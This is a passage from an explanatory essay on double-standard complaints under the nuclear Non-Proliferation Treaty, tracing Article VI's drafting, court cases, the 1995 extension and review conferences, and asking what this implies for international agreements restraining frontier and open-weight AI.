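# Double-standard charges under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and what they imply for agreements to restrain AI

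## The nuclear bargain and the charge of a double standard

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, and almost every country now belongs to it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that 191 states have joined. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counts 190 parties. The difference is North Korea, which joined and then withdrew.

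The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves nuclear weapons with five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and obliges its other members to do without them. In exchange, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all parties promised to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. For decades, states without the weapons have complained that the five enjoy the benefits of this bargain without meeting their obligations. The complaint now interests people who work on artificial intelligence because, under an agreement to limit AI, a few leading countries might also ask the rest to hold back.

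The treaty grew out of a fear that nuclear weapons would spread widely. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s; nine have them today. Writing in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud gives the treaty only part of the credit. He also credits American and Soviet guarantees to their allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing sense among governments that the weapons were of little use to them. With so many causes involved, the effects of the treaty's unfairness are hard to isolate. States could withdraw their support for the treaty without building weapons, or build them for reasons unrelated to fairness.

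### Who gives what

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since, so India, which tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The main duties, from the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are as follows.

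| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Transfer no nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone; help no non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Neither receive, make nor otherwise acquire nuclear weapons; seek no help in making them |
| III | Export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; follow the same export rule |
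| IV | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy; share peaceful technology | The same |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament | The same |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | The same |

Safeguards are the inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Under Article III, the original parties had to start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and have it working within eighteen months of starting. Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date", but sets no date for disarmament and names no inspector. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald recounts in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states without nuclear weapons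 regularly propose formal machinery for monitoring disarmament, and the nuclear powers reject it.

How much Article VI requires of the five nuclear-weapon states has been in dispute since it was drafted. Rauf (2020), in *The NPT at 50*, describes two schools of thought, one that sees the NPT as a nonproliferation treaty and another that sees it as a disarmament treaty. For the first school, slow disarmament is disappointing, but the treaty still achieves its main purpose, while for the second, it is closer to the five failing to keep their side of the bargain.

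The states without nuclear weapons cannot amend the treaty simply by outvoting the five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five and every party then on the IAEA's board. Article X does allow a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk, provided that it explains those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The treaty also required the parties to decide on its future after 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

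### Four complaints under one name

A double-standard charge is the complaint that a state demands restraint from others but does not accept it itself, or gives nothing in return for it. Diplomats tend to use the same words for different versions of this complaint. Tannenwald quotes Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, on a world run by the rules of "nuclear apartheid". He was talking about who may have the bomb. She also quotes an Iranian ambassador who used the same phrase against an IAEA plan for an international bank of reactor fuel, where the issue was who may make fuel. At least four such complaints need to be distinguished.

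The complaint about unequal rules concerns the agreement as written. For instance, non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, while the five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily accept them on a tiny fraction of theirs.

The charge of an unkept promise is that the stronger side has not delivered what it offered in return for an unequal rule. A state can make this charge even if it accepts the inequality. The treaty's parties normally meet every five years to review how it is working. At the 2026 review conference, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states forced out wording that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

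An exception for a friend arises when a powerful state bends a common rule for a partner, which can happen even when the text treats all states equally. The United States agreed to nuclear cooperation with India, which had built its weapons outside the treaty, while Iran, a party to the treaty, faced condemnation over its nuclear programme.

The added-duty complaint is that the stronger side asks for a further sacrifice while its own older obligations are still unmet. Many arms-control specialists want more states to give up enriching uranium, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. In Tannenwald's account, states that have already forgone the bomb see this as the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge.

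These complaints depend on one another. Tannenwald argues that international rules can be unequal if the inequality has a principled basis, and that the basis in the NPT was the exchange of nonproliferation by most states for disarmament by the five. If she is right, the unkept promise does more damage than an ordinary broken undertaking, because it removes the reason for accepting the unequal rule. It also makes the added duty harder to ask for. But the complaints have different remedies. Real progress on disarmament would answer the unkept promise and ease most of the resentment over the added duty, but it would do nothing about a favour to a friend. A government that objects to the existence of two classes would presumably keep objecting until all the warheads were gone.

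### When a complaint becomes a cost

A legitimacy cost is an observable loss of cooperation that occurs because other states think a rule is unfair. For example, a state might refuse to join a treaty, or join but refuse new duties such as the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. It might be slow to help enforce the rules when another state breaks them. A group of states might also set up a rival institution on terms they prefer. Complaints alone don't count, since states complain about treaties all the time and usually keep observing them.

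"Because" matters as much as "observable" in that definition. A refusal counts only to the extent that the state would have cooperated if it had thought the rule fair. This is often impossible to establish with confidence, but without this test every quarrel inside the treaty would count as an effect of slow disarmament.

Complaint alone fails the test because a government can denounce the treaty's two classes of states and still admit inspectors. The first public vote on the treaty suggests that words and conduct are only loosely connected. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, according to the record published by the IAEA. Of those 25, only India is still outside, going by the non-members listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. South Africa voted in favour, but it stayed out for years and built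 six warheads before dismantling them. The abstainers also included France, which already had the bomb and which the treaty would class among the privileged five, so not every abstainer was an aggrieved have-not. This does not show that the early objections were harmless. Brazil and Argentina also abstained and stayed outside in the treaty's early years, and a long delay in joining is a real loss of cooperation if unfairness caused it.

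The central disagreement is over whether unfairness has much effect. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Christopher Ford (2011), who has served as an American nonproliferation official, calls the fairness critique of the NPT overrated. He argues that ordinary moral objections to a division between haves and have-nots are beside the point when a weapon can destroy civilisation. In his view, an unequal arrangement is good if it prevents catastrophe, and a fairer distribution of bombs would make nobody safer. He also finds it awkward that some critics say nuclear weapons are useless and can safely be given up, while also saying that it is a grave injustice to be without them.

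This argument is mostly about whether the complaint is right, and it doesn't establish how much harm the complaint does. Ford concedes that talk of unfairness will go on affecting diplomacy, either out of genuine resentment or as a "cynical rationalization" for seeking the weapons. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in a bomb regularly make the same complaint. This shows that the grievance is more than a cover story for would-be proliferators, but not whether those states do anything differently because of it. Some may use the grievance to bargain for things they wanted anyway, such as easier access to technology.

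Inconsistency does not always count against a powerful state. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Martha Finnemore (2009) argues that in a world with one dominant power, unrestrained hypocrisy undermines that power's legitimacy, while judicious hypocrisy can help it combine its ideals with its interests. On this view, a principle may still have some effect even if a state falls short of it for a long time. The damage depends on how far the state departs from the principle and how little it seems to care.

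Iran's recent debate about leaving the NPT shows how hard the sorting is in practice. In October 2026 the Paydari Front, a hardline faction, called for withdrawal and objected to the treaty's division of countries into haves and have-nots. In the same statement it said that recent wars had proved Iran's need for nuclear weapons as a deterrent, according to Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, from the Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to the Iranian government. On 1 November the foreign minister said that Iran remained a member and upheld its commitments. Later that month the head of the parliament's national security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave, as the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. If Iran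 leaves, its diplomats will no doubt mention the double standard. But a country that American and Israeli forces have attacked would have a strong motive to leave even without the double standard, and on this evidence the charge seems to accompany the decision.

### The same question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. In a restraint agreement, states agree to forgo or limit the development or release of some AI systems. The agreement could be as broad as a halt to training models above some level of capability, or as narrow as a rule against publishing them.

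An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or switch the service off. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this for copies that other people run, and it has no practical way to recall those copies.

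Would the United States lose legitimacy, as critics say the nuclear powers have, if it promoted open-weight models while asking other countries to forgo frontier AI? The question is hypothetical, and only the record of US policy on open models and foreign AI can show what Washington has actually asked of other countries.

The nuclear comparison also needs adjusting, because keeping something that others must forgo is different from spreading something that others are asked not to build. The five nuclear powers keep their weapons, but Article I forbids them to transfer those weapons to anyone, including allies, which matches the other parties' duty not to receive them. A country that published the weights of a frontier model would be doing nearly the reverse by giving the system away. Other governments would have less reason to complain of being shut out, but more reason to ask why a system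 too dangerous for them to build was safe for an American company to publish. A downloaded model would still not give them the chips, data and engineers needed to make the next one, which are what a request to forgo building would restrict.

If the published models fall below an agreement's threshold for restriction, releasing them looks like the sharing of peaceful technology under Article IV, a benefit that helps persuade states to accept restraint. Releasing models above the threshold looks more like a breach of Article I. The nuclear treaty's threshold could be fairly sharp because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium and inspectors know which plants produce them. In 2023, Robichaud thought computing power was the most likely equivalent for AI, but he saw no consensus on which AI activities were unsafe and noted that safety experts worried about civilian systems as much as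 military ones.

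## How the disarmament article was written, and what it requires

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty in 1965. Both drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, where governments usually state their purposes rather than their duties. An article on disarmament followed more than two years later, after states without nuclear weapons had pressed for it, but the two superpowers removed much of what those states wanted before accepting it. What the five nuclear-weapon states promised, and so what they can fairly be accused of breaking, depends a good deal on those changes.

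### The demand for balance

In November 1965, the UN General Assembly set five principles for the treaty in Resolution 2028. One was an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Another was that the treaty should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and particularly nuclear disarmament. General and complete disarmament meant eliminating weapons of mass destruction and cutting conventional forces. American and Soviet policymakers both thought this goal virtually impossible to negotiate, according to Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of declassified American documents.

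The talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The two superpowers chaired it jointly, and eight of its members were non-aligned. Mohamed Shaker, who sat in the Egyptian delegation, wrote the fullest history of the drafting, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). He describes a basic split over whether to link the treaty to other disarmament measures. The superpowers wanted it to stand alone because they feared that the disagreements blocking those other measures would block the treaty too. They also called its inequality more apparent than real, pointing out that they had accepted obligations in the Partial Test-Ban Treaty of 1963 without asking the non-nuclear states for anything comparable.

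Most other governments wanted some link. In 1965 India and Sweden proposed a package that combined nonproliferation with security guarantees, a freeze on making nuclear weapons, a ban on all nuclear tests, and an end to producing fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) for military use. India later proposed that no country should make any more nuclear weapons. This would have left existing arsenals in place but applied the same rule to everyone from then on.

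American allies had similar complaints. In May 1967 Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that it would be hard to persuade non-nuclear countries to join unless the treaty included a commitment to disarm. Foster offered a statement of intentions, with a later conference to check on progress. A State Department planner had warned in April that non-nuclear countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

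The superpowers nevertheless kept disarmament in the preamble when they submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967. A month later Foster's agency, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was still advising the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to leave it there. *Current NPT Issues*, a secret memorandum from the agency's acting director, argued that a binding article would raise the question of verification and prove "non-negotiable". It suggested that a review conference could consider whether the parties were fulfilling the preamble's purposes.

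### Mexico's compromise

Mexico had already proposed such an article. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, presented the text on 19 September in a speech recorded in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967). He accepted the superpowers' main objection and said that demanding specific disarmament measures in the treaty itself would be tantamount to opposing any treaty. He argued that the nuclear powers could promise to pursue future agreements with one another, but not to conclude them. Castañeda called this an "imperfect obligation" because no sanctions would back it, but he thought it would be worth more than a statement of intention.

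Castañeda's draft would have bound each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", towards further agreements to ban all nuclear tests, stop making nuclear weapons, liquidate stockpiles, and eliminate the weapons and their means of delivery. It listed a treaty on general and complete disarmament last, as a separate item. Castañeda had noticed that the preamble seemed to make each of the other steps wait for that treaty, and he wanted to remove the condition.

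The day before the meeting, the United States had announced a limited missile-defence system, and the American delegate, Adrian Fisher, had to explain at the meeting why it would not speed up the arms race. A Mexican diplomat later reported that the non-aligned delegations had taken the announcement badly. They expected the nuclear powers to go on arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

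Burr documents how the superpowers then changed the Mexican text. The American delegation objected to "all speed" because it "might make it possible at review conferences to charge nuclear powers with failure". American diplomats therefore foresaw, before the treaty existed, that nuclear powers could be accused of not keeping a promise, and they chose the treaty's words partly to make that accusation harder to bring. The list of measures was also dropped, since Fisher saw no prospect of agreeing on one with Moscow. He also said Washington would find it very hard to endorse abolishing nuclear weapons ahead of general disarmament, presumably because NATO relied on them against larger Soviet conventional forces.

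The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, was more relaxed about having an article. He said the two countries would be negotiating in Geneva for many years anyway, so acknowledging this in the treaty would do no harm. But the Soviets refused an American reference to verification because they thought it might make non-nuclear countries suspicious. The State Department settled for the phrase "effective measures". The Soviets offered to drop the word "nuclear" before "disarmament" to address another American worry.

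The result appeared as Article VI in the drafts of 18 January 1968. Three weeks later the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that it was considerably weaker than Mexico's version. She asked for the words "at an early date" to be added, for the word "nuclear" to be restored, and for a test ban to be mentioned somewhere in the treaty. The State Department praised the "moderation and reasonableness" of her requests and accepted them with slight changes, mainly to win non-aligned votes. The Soviet Union agreed in March.

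The main requests fared as follows.

| Government | What it asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| India | A halt to all manufacture of nuclear weapons; a solemn obligation on the nuclear powers to negotiate reductions | A duty to negotiate, with no halt |
| Mexico | Negotiation "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of measures; a right to leave if a review found too little disarmament | A duty to negotiate, with no list; a right to leave only over "extraordinary events" |
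| Romania | A duty to adopt specific measures; a reckoning if the nuclear powers had not done so within five years | A general review conference after five years |
| Brazil | A separate duty on the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate the end of the arms race and the eventual elimination of arsenals | One duty for all parties |
| Sweden | "At an early date"; "nuclear" disarmament; a mention of a test ban | All three, with the test ban in the preamble |

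Sweden was the most successful because it asked for the least. It had proposed a package of measures in 1965, but by 1968 it was arguing that a list might be counterproductive, since states might agree sooner on a measure that was not on it. Romania's idea was the most demanding because it attached a date to the promise, though Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had floated a tougher one, under which non-nuclear states would renounce nuclear weapons on condition that the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that Fisher saw Fanfani's idea as a competitor to the treaty, though he thought Rome might be looking for a way to drop it.

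### Article VI, clause by clause

The final article, a single sentence, opens with "Each of the Parties to the Treaty", so the duty falls on Fiji as well as on Russia. Mexico's draft had named only the nuclear-weapon states, and so, according to Shaker, had every other proposal before January 1968. The change helped the nuclear powers argue at the first review conference, in 1975, that all parties were responsible for disarmament. Many non-nuclear states replied that the duty fell mainly on the states that had nuclear weapons. The superpowers had admitted during the drafting that the main responsibility was theirs.

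Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith". Shaker quotes an American negotiator, Gerard Smith, who took this to exclude any duty to reach an agreement, because nobody could predict how negotiations would turn out. Many other governments regarded talks as a means to concrete results, and by 1975 non-nuclear states were arguing that the nuclear powers must agree to something within a reasonable time. Even on Smith's reading, a government that attends talks only to prevent them from succeeding is not negotiating in good faith, although its intent would be hard to prove.

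The negotiations must concern "effective measures", the phrase that replaced the American reference to verification. The article lists none, but the preamble mentions several, including an end to nuclear testing and to the manufacture of nuclear weapons. Shaker treats the preamble as a guide to what the parties had in mind.

The measures have two aims: stopping the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and "nuclear disarmament". Shaker reads "at an early date" as applying only to the first aim. In his view, the parties were to stop the arms race soon, which would then make it easier to reduce the weapons they had.

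The last part obliges the parties to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament "under strict and effective international control". If nuclear disarmament had to wait for this treaty, the nuclear powers could postpone it almost indefinitely. Shaker concludes that it does not have to wait, and the grammar supports him, since the article lists nuclear disarmament and the general treaty as separate subjects of negotiation. The preamble gives his reading less support because it still refers to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a general disarmament treaty, the wording Castañeda had objected to.

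### Must the negotiations succeed?

Christopher Ford, the former American official who thinks the fairness critique is overrated, set out the narrow reading in *Debating Disarmament* (2007). He reads Article VI as requiring every party to pursue negotiations in good faith, but not to complete them. He points out that the drafters considered and rejected stronger language. On his reading, a nuclear-weapon state that is willing to negotiate can comply even if it still has a large arsenal decades later.

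The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, went further in 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on part of that question, but they unanimously held, on a point the Assembly had not raised, that states have an obligation to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. They reasoned that Article VI requires states to achieve a precise result through negotiation.

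The Court gave this view in an advisory opinion, which carries authority but does not bind states. Ford regards the passage as an aside that the treaty's text does not support. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner is much closer to the non-nuclear states' position. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), he argues that disarmament has the same legal standing in the treaty as nonproliferation, and that the nuclear powers have wrongly treated it as secondary.

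The drafting record favours Ford on the narrow question of whether the article requires negotiations to produce a result. Castañeda, who wrote the first version, said explicitly that the nuclear powers could not undertake to conclude agreements. His draft still described negotiations "to arrive at" agreements, but the superpowers removed that phrase too. The Court's defenders can best reply that lawyers interpret a treaty mainly from its words and purpose, and use the drafting history as a secondary aid. A promise to negotiate about disarmament would make little sense if nobody intended to disarm.

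But even on Ford's narrow reading, under which the duty is to negotiate, the nuclear powers have to explain a long period without negotiations, however few warheads remain. The five kept a call to begin disarmament negotiations out of the 2026 conference document, although the call was well within that reading. They could answer that good faith does not require talks that have no prospect of success, or talks with a rival that refuses to attend. This defence may sometimes be right, but it depends on the facts of each refusal, which no inspector or tribunal routinely examines.

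### The Marshall Islands go to court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed countries, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. The Court can hear a case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and of the nine, only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance. The case against Britain relied on Article VI. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that the same duty bound them under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept through their practice.

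The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the obligation. It held that no legal dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed. A dispute existed only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant positively opposed its view. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear-armed states at international conferences, but the majority found those statements too general to meet the test. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The votes in the other two were nine to seven.

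A separate suit against the United States in American courts also failed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that American judges could not enforce Article VI without further legislation. No court has ruled on whether the nuclear powers have broken Article VI, so the charge remains a political one, which other governments can press or drop as it suits them.

### What the warhead numbers prove

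The nuclear powers usually defend themselves by saying that they have disarmed a great deal. According to Burr, the American and Russian arsenals in 2018 were 85 per cent below their Cold War levels. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 in January 2025, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and roughly nine in ten belonged to the United States or Russia. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967, the year Mexico proposed its article, to 3,748 in 2023.

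These cuts are large, and many came from treaties negotiated between Washington and Moscow, as Article VI calls for. But measuring from the 1986 peak makes the record look better than it is, because it leaves out the earlier growth. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the total rose by about three-quarters over the next eighteen years, despite Article VI's promise of an early end to the arms race.

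Critics also reply that warhead counts are the wrong measure. Burr quotes the analyst Matthew Harries, who says the article's main political contribution was "to make clear that this inequality was intended to be temporary". On this view, a nuclear power should be judged by whether it is on its way to zero. A country that retires thousands of surplus warheads while building new missiles and submarines to last for decades has shown no intention of giving up nuclear weapons. Some non-nuclear states therefore argue that modernisation contravenes Article VI even when the total number of warheads is falling.

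This reply is persuasive politically but weaker legally, because Article VI does not forbid a state to maintain or replace its weapons while it negotiates. It also requires other governments to judge intentions they can't observe directly. A submarine programme might reflect a wish to keep nuclear weapons forever, or just doubt that disarmament will come soon. Still, if Harries is right about what the article contributed, a smaller permanent arsenal does not provide it.

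### How much of a bargain was it?

The British records cast doubt on the idea that the treaty was a "grand bargain" of nonproliferation for disarmament. John Walker (2020), a Foreign Office arms-control official who edited a selection of them, noted "how relatively little attention or concern" the negotiators had for Articles IV and VI. The hardest issues for Britain were the sharing of nuclear weapons within NATO, the treaty's core prohibitions, and the IAEA's role in inspecting civil nuclear plants.

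Walker's judgement deserves weight because he has evidently read far more of the British files than he could print. But Britain was one of the countries that would keep its weapons, so its officials had every reason to concentrate on what the treaty might stop them or their allies from doing. An article that merely obliged them to negotiate posed little threat. They barely discussed it, which suggests they thought the promise would demand little of them, but this doesn't show how much the promise mattered to Mexico or Japan.

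The American documents suggest otherwise, although Burr selected them to illustrate this subject. In October 1967, Foster described the Mexican amendments as the "fall-back for which we have been preparing", because the treaty needed more balance. Officials from both superpowers spent weeks on the wording and repeatedly said they were doing it to win support. At least for them, Article VI was one of the concessions needed to get a treaty, and they worked to keep it small.

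It is much harder to show that the article also persuaded any state to give up the bomb. Shaker concedes that most non-nuclear states could not have built one on their own. He thinks they cared about the article more as a matter of principle than of security, and calls it *une question d'amour propre*, a question of self-respect. Some governments that could have built a bomb had other priorities. India wanted protection against China, and Burr judges that West Germany would need far more than a disarmament clause to sign. He adds that some non-nuclear states may already have decided that the treaty would make them safer by keeping their neighbours from getting the bomb, and that archives outside the United States might show how much the amendments changed anyone's mind.

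The "grand bargain" therefore describes how governments justified the treaty better than it describes why each one joined. For many states, Article VI made an unequal arrangement respectable by letting them sign without seeming to accept a permanently lower rank. If so, we would expect slow disarmament to cause resentment long before it caused anyone to build a weapon. We would also expect the resentment to surface when the nuclear powers needed something new from the others, as they did in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out.

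## The treaty's extension in 1995 and the review conferences since

In 1995 the nuclear powers needed the other parties' help to keep the treaty in force. Its first 25 years were over, and the parties had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The five nuclear-weapon states could not veto that decision, although they can veto amendments.

Until then, complaints about Article VI had had little effect on them. The first review conference, in 1975, expressed "serious concern" that the arms race had continued, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. The 1980 conference produced no declaration, mainly because the parties disagreed about Article VI, and the 1990 conference failed over a ban on nuclear tests. The treaty still grew from 91 parties in 1975 to 140 in 1990. Governments could join the treaty and stay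 in it while complaining about it. A failed conference left everyone's obligations unchanged, whereas a failure to agree in 1995 might have given those obligations an end date.

The non-nuclear states had limited leverage even then. Canada submitted a draft for indefinite extension with 102 co-sponsors, already a majority of the 178 parties, so its supporters could probably have won a vote. But a large minority would presumably have felt less obliged to cooperate with a permanent treaty imposed against its will. The sceptics could therefore bargain over whether to let the extension pass without a vote. They could hardly threaten to let the treaty lapse, since that would also have released their neighbours from it.

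They objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for disarmament and that Israel, which had unsafeguarded nuclear facilities, remained outside the treaty. Mexico and a group of non-aligned states offered rival drafts, and one alternative under discussion was to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time. South Africa proposed the eventual compromise, which was to extend the treaty indefinitely but also adopt principles for judging each side's conduct and a stronger review process.

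On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty without a vote. Its decision recorded that a majority favoured indefinite extension, which allowed the objectors to let it pass without endorsing it. The parties could not agree on a declaration about how well the treaty had worked.

### What the non-nuclear states received

The package consisted of three decisions and a resolution, all reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). One decision extended the treaty. Another strengthened the reviews by scheduling a preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a conference and instructing the reviews to look forward as well as back.

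The decision on principles and objectives contained the promises on disarmament. The parties were to finish negotiating a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 1996 and immediately begin talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The nuclear-weapon states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal. The decision also asked exporters to supply nuclear material only to countries that accepted full safeguards, a condition that later became important in the dispute over India.

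The resolution, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, describes it as essential to persuading the Arab states to accept the extension. The parties said much the same in 2000, when they also named Israel as the only state in the region still outside the treaty.

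In 1995 the non-nuclear states agreed to extend the treaty permanently in return for promises on disarmament. The decision did not make the extension depend on disarmament, and only the promise on test-ban negotiations had a deadline. Afterward the non-nuclear states could still refuse to approve a conference document, but the nuclear powers did not need one. The non-nuclear states had reasons to accept these terms. They too wanted a lasting barrier to new nuclear powers, and some argued that a permanent treaty would make disarmament easier.

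### The promises of 2000 and 2010

Negotiators met their deadline for the test-ban treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996. At the 2000 review conference, the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps. The most important was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely. This went well beyond Article VI's duty to negotiate, although it was a political commitment and did not amend the treaty.

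The 2010 conference repeated the undertaking in a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, wanted a convention to abolish nuclear weapons on a fixed timetable, and Egypt proposed finishing by 2025. *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* (Kile 2011) reports that the nuclear powers, with the partial exception of China, refused a firm timeline and that France called the idea unrealistic. The nuclear powers promised instead to "accelerate" progress. In the same negotiations, some non-aligned states resisted making stricter inspections a condition of nuclear supply.

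The record on the main promises is mixed.

| Promise | Year made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a test-ban treaty by 1996 | 1995 | Kept |
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force | 2000, 2010 | Not kept; nine states whose ratification it needs are still holding out |
| Refrain from test explosions in the meantime | 2000, 2010 | Largely kept, though Washington accuses China of a test in 2020 |
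| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 1995, 2000, 2010 | No treaty |
| Bring the START II arms treaty into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | START II never took effect; the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
| Bring New START into force | 2010 | Kept in 2011; the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone | 2010 | Not kept |

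Both the nuclear powers and other states have kept the test ban treaty from entering into force. Rauf lists the nine holdouts as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Britain and France have ratified the treaty, while Egypt and Iran, which often press the nuclear powers over disarmament, have not. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. President Trump's threat to resume testing has also made the existing moratorium less secure.

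New START was the strongest evidence the two largest nuclear powers could offer that they were keeping their side of the bargain. The American and Russian presidents signed it in April 2010, a month before that year's review conference. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, though a bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The limit was about 30 per cent below the previous ceiling, and each country could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year.

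New START could last no more than fifteen years, including one extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it and the United States negotiated no successor before the treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that the expiry left their arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. He also says that none of the five nuclear-weapon states is negotiating to limit or reduce its weapons, which is hard to defend even on the narrow reading of Article VI.

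### Why the conferences failed

The review conferences work by consensus, so one determined government can prevent agreement. Their results have been as follows.

| Conference | Result | Main obstacle or achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Declaration | Support for the treaty, with criticism of the arms race |
| 1980 | No declaration | Dispute over Article VI |
| 1985 | Declaration | Compromise over testing and attacks on nuclear sites |
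| 1990 | No declaration | Dispute over a test ban |
| 1995 | Extension package, but no declaration on the treaty's record | Principles, stronger reviews and the Middle East resolution |
| 2000 | Final document | Thirteen steps |
| 2005 | No substantive agreement | Dispute over the agenda and earlier promises |
| 2010 | Action plan | 64 actions and a planned Middle East conference |
| 2015 | No substantive agreement | Dispute over a Middle East conference |
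| 2022 | No substantive agreement | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No substantive agreement | Dispute over Iran |

Delegates to the 2005 review conference spent much of the month arguing about the agenda. The United States resisted being judged by the promises of 2000, while Egypt and others insisted on it. Of the conference failures since 1995, this one was the most directly connected to Article VI.

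The 2015 review conference failed over a different part of the 1995 bargain. The Middle East conference planned for 2012 had not met, and the United States blocked consensus over a new proposal to hold one. Arab governments could reasonably say that a promise made in return for their support had not been kept. But the promise concerned Israel, so progress on American or Russian disarmament would not have fulfilled it.

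The 2022 conference met a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia objected to the draft's references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces occupied. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, a first-hand account of the latest conference, Elbahtimy (2026) argues that the clashes in 2015 and 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. This is plausible, but disappointed states had accepted weak documents before, and in both years a nuclear-armed state stopped the draft for its own reasons.

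### How the 2026 draft shrank

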